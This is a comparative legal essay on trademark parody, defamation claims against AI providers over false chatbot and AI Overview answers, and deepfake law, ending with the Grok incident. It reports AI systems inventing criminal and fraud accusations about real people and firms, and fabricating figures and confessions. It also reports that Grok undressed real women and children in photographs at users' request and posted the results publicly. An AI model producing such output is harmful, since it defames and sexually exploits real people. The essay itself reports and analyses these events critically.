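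In its *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-298/23* of 8 September 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that free expression can provide due cause for using a trademark, but that merely invoking it is not enough. The person using the mark must give specific grounds for the use and show that they outweigh the owner's rights and interests. Neither the right to property nor the right to free expression is absolute.

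To strike that balance, a national court must first consider whether the speaker acted in good faith, in particular by using the mark to comment on the mark, its owner, or the owner's business practices, goods or services. The court must also consider whether the use contributes to a debate of public interest, how intensively and widely the speaker used the mark, and what the consequences are for the owner, who need not accept disproportionate harm. It counts against the speaker if the public may think the owner agrees with the message, especially when the owner tries to remain politically neutral or holds values incompatible with it.

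The Court of Justice thought that the campaign might seriously damage IKEA's reputation, and that the party's interest did not appear to prevail if it had used the marks only to strengthen and spread a political message. Pinsent Masons' *EU court clarifies when political speech can override trade mark rights* describes the Court as sceptical of the defence because immigration policy had no direct connection with the company. The Belgian court still has to verify these points and decide the case, as The Brussels Times' *Vlaams Belang's IKEA campaign runs afoul of European law* (2026) notes.

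The emphasis on comment about the mark or its owner brings something like Souter's distinction into European trademark law, even though the same court had rejected it for copyright in *Deckmyn*. The preference is understandable, since a critic of IKEA can hardly avoid naming IKEA, while a party with an asylum plan can design its own brochure. But much political humour works by putting a familiar image in an unexpected place, and the preference gives such humour less protection.

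Another difference from American law is that European law requires a party that uses IKEA's marks in a policy campaign to explain why it chose IKEA. Tushnet told the Supreme Court that noncommercial speakers "do not need good reasons to be allowed to speak". In the United States, the same party would probably defeat a dilution claim through the noncommercial exclusion without having to justify its choice.

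### T-shirts and turtles

The Constitutional Court of South Africa put the burden on the trademark owner in *Laugh It Off v. South African Breweries* (2005). Laugh It Off, a small company, sold T-shirts that altered the label of Carling Black Label beer. "Black Label" became "Black Labour" and "Carling Beer" became "White Guilt". The brewer relied on a provision much like the European one. Two lower courts had ruled for the brewer because they thought the racial message was bound to damage it.

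The Constitutional Court unanimously reversed. Justice Dikgang Moseneke held that, because the provision limits free expression, an owner must prove a likelihood of substantial economic harm to the mark, and not just that some people find the message unpleasant. The brewer had offered no evidence that anyone would buy less beer and asked the courts to infer harm from the words on the shirts. In a separate opinion, Justice Albie Sachs gave more attention to the value of humour and the danger that companies could use the cost of litigation to silence small critics.

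American judges had sometimes demanded similar evidence. Smith cites a 1983 case in which the tea company Tetley objected to a chewing gum maker's parody that replaced "tea" with "flea". Tetley claimed that customers would think of impurity and contamination, but it had no evidence of this. In 2008 another court denied the brewer of Budweiser a preliminary injunction for tarnishment over VIP's "Buttwiper" dog toy because the brewer had not shown any harm to its reputation. The court did grant one for likely confusion. The requirement in *Laugh It Off* is still stricter, because under the American statute an owner need not prove economic injury.

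The Delhi High Court reached a similar result on different grounds in *Tata v. Greenpeace* (2011). Greenpeace had published an online game, "Turtle v Tata", to protest a port project that it said threatened sea turtles. Players guided a turtle past enemies that included the logo of Tata, an Indian conglomerate. Tata requested an interim injunction to stop the game while its lawsuit was pending, and the court refused. According to Nagk and colleagues, the court found that the game was noncommercial, did not use the logo as a trademark, and was protected expression. The ruling did not finally settle Tata's claims.

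The four disputes compare as follows:

| Dispute | Target of the joke | Commercial purpose | Evidence of harm | Would the public see the joke? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog toy (US, 2026) | The whiskey brand | Yes, so no automatic exemption | Required, and the owner's was too general | Yes, which made harm less likely |
| IKEA plan (EU, 2026) | Asylum policy, not IKEA | No, the purpose was political | Court thought serious harm possible | Perhaps, but people might think IKEA agreed |
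| Beer T-shirts (South Africa, 2005) | The beer brand and the exploitation of black workers | Yes, but this did not decide the case | Required, and the owner had none | The brewer did not rely on confusion |
| Turtle game (India, 2011) | Tata's environmental record | No, which helped Greenpeace | Not enough to stop the game before trial | Players could see that it was a protest |

The target of the joke explains these results better than commercial purpose does. The three successful defendants were all joking about the brand or its owner. VIP and Laugh It Off won even though they sold goods, while the Belgian party sold nothing and will probably lose. The demand for evidence of harm also mattered a great deal in the American and South African cases. But the Court of Justice has long accepted a serious risk of harm to a mark's repute as enough, and its announcement of the IKEA ruling mentions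 no survey or lost sales.

Other cases divide more clearly between commerce and comment. In a comparison prepared for an international association of intellectual property lawyers, Nagk and colleagues report that France's highest civil court allowed Greenpeace to write the oil company Esso's name as "E$$O" in an environmental campaign. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled against a man who had registered a clothing trademark that combined the word "PUDEL" (German for poodle) with a leaping dog modelled on Puma's cat. In Brazil, the Superior Court of Justice found that a translated version of the name Johnnie Walker infringed the trademark, but declined to apply trademark law to a noncommercial blog that mocked a newspaper's name. Parodists who try to claim a joke as their own brand tend to lose. Japan's Intellectual Property High Court did uphold the watch name "Frank Miura" against Franck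 Muller, but it did so because the marks were not similar enough and did not recognize a general parody defence.

### The cartoon and the rats

The artist has a good chance of defending the mascot cartoon in all four legal systems if it criticizes the mascot's owner, for instance over selling equipment to an army accused of atrocities. The cartoon would then concern the owner's business practices, which is a sign of good faith under the IKEA ruling. In South Africa, the owner would need evidence of likely economic harm. In India, the artist could rely on the ruling on the turtle game, and in the United States, on the exclusions for parody and noncommercial use.

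If the artist is angry about a war the company has no part in and chose its mascot only because everyone knows it, the cartoon becomes satire. In the United States, it would still be noncommercial. In Europe, it would look more like the IKEA campaign, because the artist could have made the point with another character. But the Belgian party associated IKEA with proposals that the public might think the company supported, whereas nobody would think a company had approved a drawing of its own mascot as a war criminal. That should help the artist, even though the image is more degrading. The owner may also have copyright in the mascot's appearance, in which case an American court would have to apply Souter's distinction between parody and satire directly.

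The rat video is not a parody because it resembles real footage from a restaurant kitchen and contains no sign that it is fake. The maker might later claim that it mocked the chain's low standards, but a critical purpose would not make the video noticeably different from real footage. In Europe, a claim of good faith would also be weak, because comment about an owner's business is hardly in good faith when the speaker has presented invented facts as real. The chain could still lose its tarnishment claim because the use may be noncommercial.

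Small changes could turn the video into a parody without making it look less realistic. If the rats wore chef's hats, tasted the soup and sent a dish back because it was cold, the fur, steam and lighting might look exactly as they would in a real recording, but viewers would know that rats do not behave this way.

### When a parody no longer announces itself

Judges have mostly assumed that the audience will recognize a parody. In the 2023 dog toy decision, Kagan reasoned that people are unlikely to think a company is mocking its own product. Smith called it a "common-sense conclusion" that people understand an unsubtle parody as a joke. Both were discussing a squeaky rubber bottle, and a viewer could tell from the material alone that it was not whiskey, just as a reader can tell from the lines of a cartoon that it is not a photograph.

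Mocking a company in a video used to require actors, a set and editing, and the result often looked crude enough that viewers could tell it was a joke. With realistic AI output, a joke can have the same visual quality as a news report, so the audience has to recognize it from its content, from where it appears, or from a label.

An absurd event can be enough to show viewers that a video is a joke, as it apparently was in the spy video with Donald Trump and Nvidia's chief executive. Viewers are most likely to mistake parody for fact when the picture is realistic and the event is plausible. A company's fake announcement of a small, irritating new fee may be excellent parody in a drawing but pass for fact in a video. A court could not apply the common-sense conclusion of the dog toy case to such a video and would need evidence of how viewers understood it.

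Where an item appears online is an unreliable sign of whether it is parody. Hustler's readers had bought a magazine known for crude jokes, and its table of contents listed the Falwell page as fiction and parody. A clip posted by a well-known satirical account has similar protection until someone reposts it without the account's name, leaving new viewers without the information that marked it as a joke. It would be harsh to hold the satirist responsible for every later viewer's mistake. A claim would be fairer against the person who turned the parody into a hoax by removing the context and presenting the clip as real.

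A label such as "parody video" can replace some of the missing information if viewers notice it. In a dispute over the use of the Libertarian Party's name, one federal appeals court accepted that disclaimers avoided confusion. But a disclaimer does not settle a case. In 2018, McNamee found confusion likely despite the notice on the back of the dog toy. Hustler's small print probably mattered less than the absurdity of the story.

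A parody does not need a label to qualify as one. In *Campbell*, Justice Souter saw no reason to require parodists to state the obvious, and labels would make some jokes much less funny. If courts presumed that unlabelled items were hoaxes, they would penalize people who make obvious jokes because other people's jokes are unclear. Laws that require labels on political deepfakes have already drawn similar objections.

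The wording of a label also matters. "Made with AI" describes how someone produced a video, not whether the event happened, so a viewer of the rat video could conclude that someone had used AI to reconstruct a real infestation. "This event is invented" would correct that mistake more directly, but a hoaxer has no reason to write it, and a provider that labels videos automatically usually cannot know whether the user is illustrating a fact, a joke or a lie.

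Even a clear label has limited effects. Someone can crop it out or remove it with a free tool. Labelling a political video does not change its target, so a European court could still find that the video exploited a mark's reputation for an unrelated cause. A label also cannot undo an unpleasant association that forms even when viewers know the video is fake. The strongest reason to label a realistic fake is therefore to prevent false belief, which is mainly the concern of defamation law.

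## False statements about companies and people

Defamation law can help organizations that tarnishment law does not protect, if someone has made a believable false statement about them. But judges developed the rules for human speakers, and several claimants have now asked courts to apply them to AI-generated text.

### What a claimant must prove

The elements of defamation vary slightly by jurisdiction. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) listed five under Delaware law. The statement must be defamatory, meaning that it would lower someone's reputation. The speaker must publish it to a third party, it must refer to the claimant, the third party must understand that it is defamatory, and it must cause injury. Telling one other person counts as publishing.

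American claimants must also prove fault. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) and the decisions that extended it, public figures must prove actual malice, meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. They do not have to prove spite. The evidence must be clear and convincing, a higher standard than in most civil cases. A private claimant can usually recover proven losses by showing negligence, a lack of reasonable care.

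Countries also differ on who has to prove whether a statement was true or false. An American claimant generally has to prove that the statement was false, at least on matters of public concern. In England, the defendant has to prove that a defamatory statement was true. German courts put a similar burden on the defendant when a factual claim seriously damages a reputation.

### Companies and charities as claimants

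Companies, charities and other organizations can sue over harm to their own reputations. Government bodies in the United States and England cannot, so a police force in either country could not sue over a fake clip like the one in the Philippines.

An organization can claim fewer kinds of injury than a person can. In the Delaware case, the claimant's fear of an attack on his family was enough, at that early stage, to meet Tennessee's requirement of actual harm. A company cannot claim such fear and would have to show lost business or lower standing in the community. Some American states presume injury from certain accusations, such as dishonesty in business, but the Constitution limits this presumption when the subject is a matter of public concern.

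In England, the Defamation Act 2013 requires every claimant to show serious harm to reputation. A body that trades for profit must also show that the statement has caused, or is likely to cause, serious financial loss. A charity that does not trade for profit needs to show only serious harm to its reputation.

In the United States, a well-known company may count as a public figure, though courts have no single test. In *Snead v. Redland Aggregates* (1993), a federal appeals court considered how well known the company was in the relevant area, what kind of business it ran and how much media attention it normally received. Fame can therefore make a defamation claim harder for a company to win, although it helps with a tarnishment claim.

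### Criticism of a product

False statements about a company's products, such as that its loudspeakers distort music, may fall under a separate claim from false statements about the company itself, such as that it cheats its customers. American lawyers call this separate claim product disparagement or trade libel. The claimant has to prove that the statement was false and caused a specific monetary loss, and usually also that the speaker knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Courts do not presume the loss and often expect the claimant to name customers it lost, although a fall in sales may be enough if the statement spread widely and the company can rule out other causes.

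*Bose v. Consumers Union* (1984) concerned a magazine review that said the sound of instruments played through a Bose loudspeaker tended to wander "about the room". The trial judge found that the sound moved along the wall between the speakers, and ruled for Bose. The Supreme Court held that the reviewer's inaccurate wording did not prove actual malice, so Bose lost. This rule gives honest reviewers considerable protection but gives very little to someone who invents a defect.

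English law has a similar claim, called malicious falsehood. By statute, the claimant does not have to prove a specific loss if the falsehood is in writing or another permanent form and is likely to cause financial damage.

### How a picture can state a fact

Because a picture doesn't state anything in words, a court has to decide what a reasonable viewer would conclude from it. In 1894 the English Court of Appeal accepted that a waxwork could be defamatory. Madame Tussauds had placed a figure of Alfred Monson close to its Chamber of Horrors, which suggested that he was guilty of murder, although his trial in Scotland had ended in a verdict of "not proven". A realistic fake video suggests more directly that the event it shows took place.

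A fake can also be false because it attributes words to someone who never said them. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), the US Supreme Court explained that an invented quotation can damage a reputation because it suggests that the supposed speaker holds the attitude it expresses. The same reasoning applies to a forged poster or an AI-generated company spokesperson.

The text around a picture can remove the picture's false meaning. In *Charleston v News Group Newspapers* (1995), two actors from the soap opera *Neighbours* sued over newspaper pictures that showed their faces on the bodies of people having sex. The accompanying article explained that the makers of a computer game had created the pictures without the actors' consent. The House of Lords rejected the claim because an ordinary reader would read enough of the article to learn this, even though many people probably looked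 only at the pictures and the headline.

Exaggeration is protected if nobody would take it literally, which is why Hustler's parody of Jerry Falwell was not libel. Opinion is protected too, but in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the Supreme Court refused to exempt everything that a writer calls an opinion, because "in my opinion Jones is a liar" implies that the writer knows of lies Jones has told. A reviewer can call a restaurant's soup disgusting, but saying there was a rat in it is a factual claim that evidence can disprove.

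### Four disputes over AI answers

Mark Walters, an American radio host and gun rights advocate, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT told a journalist named Riehl that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Riehl, who sat on the board of a gun rights foundation, had asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving the foundation. According to ABA Journal, the magazine of the American Bar Association, ChatGPT first replied that it could not open the link to the lawsuit and produced the false story only after further questions. Riehl determined within about an hour and a half that the story was false and never published it.

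In late 2024, Wolf River Electric, a solar panel installer in Minnesota, noticed that customers were cancelling contracts. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, former customers said they had searched for the company on Google and read that it had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No government had ever sued the company. Wolf River blames AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results, and alleges that none of the numerous sources cited in the overview contained the claim.

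Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, is suing Google for $15 million. His complaint lists 22 false statements that Google's AI tools allegedly made about him, including accusations of sexual assault, a criminal conviction and a guilty plea after shooting a man in the leg. A Google spokesperson replied that the issues mostly concerned errors in an older chatbot, Bard, that the company had "addressed in 2023" (PPC Land, *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*), but the complaint dates the statements to between August and October 2025. Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over a similar falsehood but dropped that case (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026).

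The fourth dispute began in January 2026, when someone searched Google for a Munich publishing house together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overview answered "Yes" and described the publisher and a subsidiary as known for dubious business practices, such as luring customers into subscriptions and demanding money from people who had already paid. It had confused the publishers with other businesses, and the first source it cited was a law firm's warning that did not mention them. The publishers complained by email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address, directed them to an online form and, three weeks later, asked for more information. The regional court, LG München I (2026), ordered Google not to repeat most of the statements, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation.

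| Dispute | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI | Georgia trial court, 19 May 2025 | Judgment for OpenAI without a trial, after both sides had gathered evidence |
| Wolf River v. Google | Federal court in Minnesota, 9 January 2026 | Case sent back to state court, with no ruling on defamation |
| Munich publishers v. Google | Regional court, 28 May 2026 | Interim injunction against Google, which announced an appeal in June |
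| Starbuck v. Google | Delaware trial court, 24 July 2026 | Google's motion to dismiss denied, so the case can proceed to discovery |

No American court has yet ordered an AI company to pay damages in any of these cases. Starbuck's success is also modest. In Delaware, a complaint survives if recovery is "reasonably conceivable", whereas federal courts require it to be plausible. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026) describes the state's pleading rules as unusually permissive. Google also agreed to assume, for this motion only, that an AI output can be defamatory, so Adams did not decide that question.

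### Whether anyone else saw the answer

Even if a chatbot gives an answer only once, that counts as publication if the recipient is not the claimant. Riehl was apparently the only reader in Walters's case, and OpenAI won on grounds other than lack of publication.

Google argued that Starbuck had not shown who received the 22 statements, or in what circumstances. Starbuck replied that his children and colleagues had seen them, that two people had approached him about output they had received from Google's AI, and that, according to the AI's own output, it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google pointed out that Starbuck was calling the AI a habitual liar while relying on it for this number. Adams answered that she could not assume, at this stage, that the AI's output was always false.

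That is a fair application of Delaware's pleading rule, but the number is poor evidence. A chatbot normally cannot look up what it has told other users, and it can invent a precise figure just as it can invent a criminal record. Google's records would be much better. Starbuck's lawyer acknowledged at the hearing that the two people who had approached him would have to be named and questioned.

A company whose only evidence is the answer to its own prompt has the same problem Getty had with its watermark experiment. Wolf River has better evidence because its customers told it what they had read. In Munich, the publishers needed to show only that the overviews had appeared in response to a search, since they wanted an injunction rather than damages. Emailed copies and a printout of a results page were enough.

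### Whether a reader would take it as fact

In Walters's case, Judge Tracie Cason concluded that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have understood the answer as stating actual facts. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce "flat-out fictional responses". The lawsuit was newer than the model's training data, and ChatGPT had already failed to open the document and displayed repeated warnings about errors. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) adds that Riehl admitted not believing the answer.

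Few readers have as many reasons for doubt as the reader in *Walters*. One Wolf River customer cancelled a $150,000 contract after reading about the supposed lawsuit, even though the chief executive had assured the customer that the story was false. The reasoning in *Walters* would give a provider much less protection against a claim based on a reader like this customer.

Adams distinguished *Walters* on two grounds. First, Delaware law requires only that a third party would understand the statement as defamatory, not proof that the recipient believed it. Second, Cason had ruled after both sides had gathered evidence about what Riehl knew and saw, whereas Starbuck's case had no such evidence yet.

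The Munich court found that ordinary search engine users had no particular reason to check the links below the overview, because it was complete and understandable in itself and gave no sign that it might be unreliable. German courts already apply this approach to people who read only the front page of a newspaper, and hold publishers liable for a false headline that makes sense without the article. The House of Lords took nearly the opposite view of such readers in the *Neighbours* case, so an English court might give more weight to the links.

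Google also argued that the links showed the information came from other people. LG München I rejected this because the overview had its own wording and structure and contained accusations that appeared in none of the linked pages. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) gives the third reason as the lack of any other remedy for victims. They could not sue the owners of the linked pages, who had never made the accusations, and Google would otherwise be required to act only against obvious violations. The court therefore treated the overview as Google's own statement and denied it the protection that German law gives to ordinary search results.

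Stanciuc (2026), in *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*, suggested that the decision could affect every AI answer engine if it holds. It may not hold, since four days later a regional court in Berlin took a different view in a dispute over trademarks and unfair competition. The Berlin court found that users understand AI-generated search results as summaries of other people's websites, and refused to treat them as the search engine's own commercial communication. The law firm Grünecker, comparing the two rulings in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), considers the Berlin approach closer to the traditional European distinction between authors and intermediaries. That may be right when a summary repeats what the websites contain, but it is much less convincing when the summary includes an accusation found on none of them, because the search engine is then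 not passing on anyone else's statement.

### Whose fault counts

When a newspaper prints a falsehood, a court can ask what the reporter and editor knew, but nobody at OpenAI read the answer about Walters before Riehl did. The court therefore has to examine the company's earlier decisions, such as how it built and tested the system, or later ones, such as what it did after a complaint.

Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that it would make mistakes. Cason rejected this argument because it amounted to strict liability, making anyone who operated a language model liable for every error, however careful they had been. Walters had to show what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently, but offered no evidence of this. OpenAI's expert gave uncontradicted testimony that the company led the industry in its efforts to reduce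 errors.

*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, calls the lawsuit terrible and draws only limited lessons from it. Among other concerns, it notes that a company as large as OpenAI practically sets the industry standard and so will probably always meet it, while smaller developers may not. AEI, a Washington think tank, views the ruling more favourably and expects it to encourage AI companies to reduce errors. Both effects are possible. A better-prepared claimant would bring its own expert, who could test whether competing models make fewer false accusations or whether an inexpensive safeguard, such as checking a claim against its cited source, would have caught the error.

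Walters also had to prove actual malice because he counted as a public figure, with 1.2 million listeners for each quarter-hour of his programme. He had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known the answer would probably be false. This requirement is almost impossible to meet for a statement that a model generates on the spot, unless someone has warned the company beforehand.

Starbuck says he warned Google. He complained publicly in December 2023 and February 2024, and his letters reached Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements. Adams explained that actual malice must be "brought home" to the people in the organization who were responsible for the publication. The letters could support such a finding if they identified the same falsehoods and reached people who could act on them but did nothing. Adams had not seen the letters but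 accepted that all of this was possible. She did not rule out that the responsible people could include members of a legal department, because running an AI system is a team effort.

This theory is the most promising way for a public figure to prove actual malice against a provider, but it has a technical weakness. Unlike a newspaper, which can delete an article, a provider has no stored sentence to delete, and its model may later produce the same accusation in different words or a new one about the same person. Google could argue that knowing about one error does not mean it knew the next answer would be false. That argument would be weaker if Google could have blocked answers about a named person and chose not to.

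Starbuck also alleges that Google deliberately engineered the AI to harm him, again citing an admission the AI generated. Adams called the theory "sensational" but declined to disregard it before discovery. The theory deserves little weight without documents or testimony, because a chatbot can generate a confession in response to leading questions.

The Munich court did not need to find Google at fault, because German law allows an injunction against anyone who directly causes an unlawful interference. The court suggested that a provider's duty to check an answer might begin only when someone complains, but it left the question open because the publishers had complained twice and Google had not compared the overview with its sources. German law would require fault for damages, so the ruling does not settle whether Google would have to pay for a first mistake.

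The court also gave the overview less protection than a human opinion. It classified the phrase about dubious business practices as an opinion because the phrase contained a judgement as well as facts. That classification would normally favour the speaker, but this opinion was based on false facts, and it came from an algorithm rather than from a conviction anyone had formed. The publishers lost on two smaller points. They had not shown that a claim that they worked with a debt collection company was false, and another statement did not appear in either overview.

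### Whether a disclaimer helps

In *Walters*, OpenAI's warnings made it less reasonable to take the answer as fact, and they were also evidence that the company had taken care. Tedone (2026), in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, treats the rulings on meaning and fault as independent reasons for the result, so either would have been enough. OpenAI also won on a third ground, because Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual damage.

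As Goldman's blog observes, if a general warning about errors were always enough to protect a provider, there would be no point in suing over a chatbot's errors. Defamation law has traditionally given less protection than that to people who repeat an accusation and add that it may not be true. A general warning also appears under every answer, so it does not help a reader tell a false sentence from the true ones around it. In *Walters*, Riehl had much more specific reasons for doubt, including the failed link. The case is therefore stronger support for a provider whose system indicates that a particular answer is unreliable than for one that prints the same warning on every page.

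Adams refused to consider Google's disclaimers because she did not know their wording, how prominent they were or which users had seen them. A provider will need records on all three points. A warning may also disappear when someone copies the answer into an email.

In Munich, Google argued that users know not to blindly trust AI-generated information. The court replied that someone who makes a false statement is normally liable even if the audience could have found the truth with more research. It added that the overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link, which makes it awkward for Google to promote them as a convenience while defending them as unreliable. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) quotes Google's reply that the case concerns "specific and narrow errors", not how overviews work in general.

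### The firm, the restaurant and the charity

The false chatbot answer is a typical defamation problem. It identifies the regional firm, and the firm can use court records to show that nobody sued it for fraud. The firm cannot claim tarnishment because it has no famous mark, but its obscurity helps it in a defamation case. Unless it is prominent in its region, it will probably be a private claimant and need to prove only negligence. Even negligence may be difficult to prove for the first wrong answer, as it was in Walters. The case becomes much stronger if the firm complains and the chatbot then repeats the story.

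Wolf River's other difficulty is proving that the overviews caused its losses. The company put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at between $110 million and $210 million. A customer who names Google as the reason for cancelling is good evidence of causation for at least one contract. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) considers the case considerably stronger than earlier ones because the company appears to be a private figure with evidence of real losses.

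If the regional firm were American, it might still rely on *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), even if only one person saw the answer and nobody cancelled anything. In that case, a credit agency had mistakenly told five subscribers that a construction company was bankrupt. The Supreme Court allowed the jury to presume damages without proof of actual malice because the report was not a matter of public concern. A report about fraud may well be a matter of public concern, however, as the embezzlement story about Walters was. In England, the firm's claim would fail without serious financial loss. In Germany, the firm could ask for an injunction if other courts follow the Munich court.

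The restaurant chain can sue the maker of the rat video for defamation even though its tarnishment claim was weak. The video makes a factual claim about how the chain runs its kitchens, and it does not matter whether the maker had a commercial purpose. The chain is probably a public figure and so would have to prove actual malice, which is easy against someone who invented the rats but much harder against the thousands of people who shared the video because they believed it. If a court treated the video as an attack on the food rather than the company, the chain would have to prove a specific loss, which would mean separating the video's effect on sales from everything else that affected them that month. The chain also has to show that viewers would recognize the kitchen as its own, which the logo should do.

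Defamation law helps the charity most. A realistic poster with its logo above a racist slogan falsely suggests that the charity wrote or approved the slogan, as an invented quotation would. The charity does not have to be widely known or show that the poster was connected with selling anything. Whoever forged the poster knew that it was false. In England, the charity would have to show serious harm to its reputation, and messages from departing donors would be useful evidence of that harm.

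The charity could win in defamation, though, only if a reasonable person could think it had printed the slogan. If the slogan were too outlandish for that, the charity's claim would fail however many people found the poster disgusting, as would a claim by the owner of the mascot in the war-criminal cartoon.

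## Fake images of public figures

Defamation law offers no remedy for a picture that nobody believes, however cruel it is. A politician can still invoke rights that protect a person's face, voice, body or private life. Legislators in several countries have been adding to those rights since generative AI made faces and voices easy to fake.

### Rights that only people have

The right of publicity lets people control the commercial use of their identity. A federal appeals court gave it that name in 1953, in a dispute between two chewing gum companies over pictures of baseball players. State law governs it, so its scope varies. California's statute applies when someone knowingly uses a person's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness on products or in advertising without consent. It exempts news, public affairs and sports broadcasts, and political campaigns. In 2024 Tennessee extended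 its law to imitated voices and to software whose main purpose is to produce a person's likeness without permission.

Art has some protection too. In 2001 the California Supreme Court ruled against an artist who had sold T-shirts with a realistic drawing of the Three Stooges, a comedy act, because the drawing added nothing significant to their likeness. Under that test, selling mugs with an AI-made portrait of a politician is risky, but a picture of the same politician fighting in a fantasy battle is probably safe. The test doesn't come up for most degrading pictures, because the people who post them are not selling or advertising anything.

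False light is a privacy claim against publicity that portrays someone falsely in a way a reasonable person would find highly offensive. The portrayal does not have to damage the person's reputation. A fake picture of a politician sobbing at the grave of a child who never existed might qualify, even though it makes the politician look sympathetic. In *Time v. Hill* (1967), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to prove actual malice when the subject is of public interest, as public figures must in defamation cases. Several states reject false light altogether. Minnesota's highest court did so in a 1998 case against Wal-Mart because it feared restricting speech, though it accepted other privacy claims.

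The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation covers information about any identifiable living person, including realistic fake images. The person shown can therefore ask a website to erase the picture. The regulation does not apply to purely private use, and member states must make exemptions for journalism, art and literature where free expression requires them.

None of these rights protects an organization itself. The *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, denies corporations any personal right of privacy, and the European regulation protects only human beings. In 2011, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected AT&T's claim to "personal privacy" for its documents under a freedom of information statute.

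### The 48-hour rule for intimate pictures

President Trump signed the Take It Down Act on 19 May 2025. It prohibits knowingly publishing intimate images of someone without consent, whether the images are authentic or synthetic (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 2026). The act covers a fake only if a reasonable person could not distinguish it from a real picture. If the person shown is an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the publisher intended or caused harm, and that the picture is not a matter of public concern.

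The act's second part took effect a year later. Platforms must now let people report intimate pictures of themselves, and must remove a reported picture and any identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request, according to Inside Privacy's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act’s Notice and Removal Requirements Enter Into Effect*. Digital Watch's *FTC guidance sets out platform duties under Take It Down Act* lists social media, messaging, gaming, and image- and video-sharing services among those the rule may cover. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the rule and can seek civil penalties of $53,088 per violation, according to its *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026).

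Enforcement began quickly. *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, reports that the FTC sent warning letters to a dozen companies the day after the deadline, and that federal prosecutors in New York announced two arrests. It also points out that nobody knows what counts as "reasonable efforts" to find identical copies. A cropped or recoloured version is not identical, so the victim may have to report it again.

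Unlike the criminal part, the removal rule has no exception for news or matters of public concern. A platform is not liable for removing a lawful picture in good faith, but ignoring a valid request can be expensive, so a cautious platform will remove doubtful pictures. The definition of an intimate picture requires nudity or sexual conduct, which limits the damage to other speech but also leaves out many pictures that humiliate people, including a fake that puts a real woman in a bikini.

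### Millions of pictures from Grok

That gap matters because bikinis were among the most common requests in the largest known incident of this kind. On 29 December 2025 X introduced a feature that let users alter real photographs with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Users sent photographs of women and children to Grok's public account and asked it to undress them, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually. Grok posted the results on X.

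Three groups tried to measure what followed. The New York Times published its own estimate in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026). The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, extrapolated from a random sample, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The research group AI Forensics did a smaller study of posts that mentioned Grok, which Computer Weekly reported.

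| Who counted | Period | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | Nine days | 4.4 million images posted by Grok | At least 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 9 January | Random sample of 20,000 from 4.6 million images | 65% were sexualized, or about 3 million |
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | 50,000 posts mentioning Grok | 53% contained people in "minimal attire" |

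The first two totals differ partly because the newspaper's figure is a deliberately low estimate for women only, while the nonprofit also counted men and children. The nonprofit used AI to help classify its sample. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* puts the number of sexualized pictures in that sample at 12,995. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, the nonprofit did not examine the prompts or the original photographs, or establish whether anyone had consented. Some users may have altered pictures of themselves, and some originals may already have been revealing, so the totals measure sexualized output rather than victims or crimes.

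The most widely repeated figure is the nonprofit's estimate of 23,338 sexualized images of children. It is based on roughly 101 sampled pictures, each representing about 231 others. Sampling error gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, not counting any mistakes in judging age. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, a stronger claim than the method supports. Even the low end of the range is well over a thousand pictures a day.

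X limited the feature to paying users around 9 January and blocked some edits that undressed people on 14 January, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reports that the company promised to stop Grok from undressing real people where this is illegal. Engadget reported that the separate Grok app still undressed real people after the restrictions on X. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit AI-made pictures still on the service.

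Regulators have moved much more slowly than users. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation of X on 12 January, and its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still listed the case as open in October. The investigation is about X's duties as a platform. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that Ofcom cannot pursue the standalone Grok service for producing illegal pictures, because the Online Safety Act does not cover that kind of generation.

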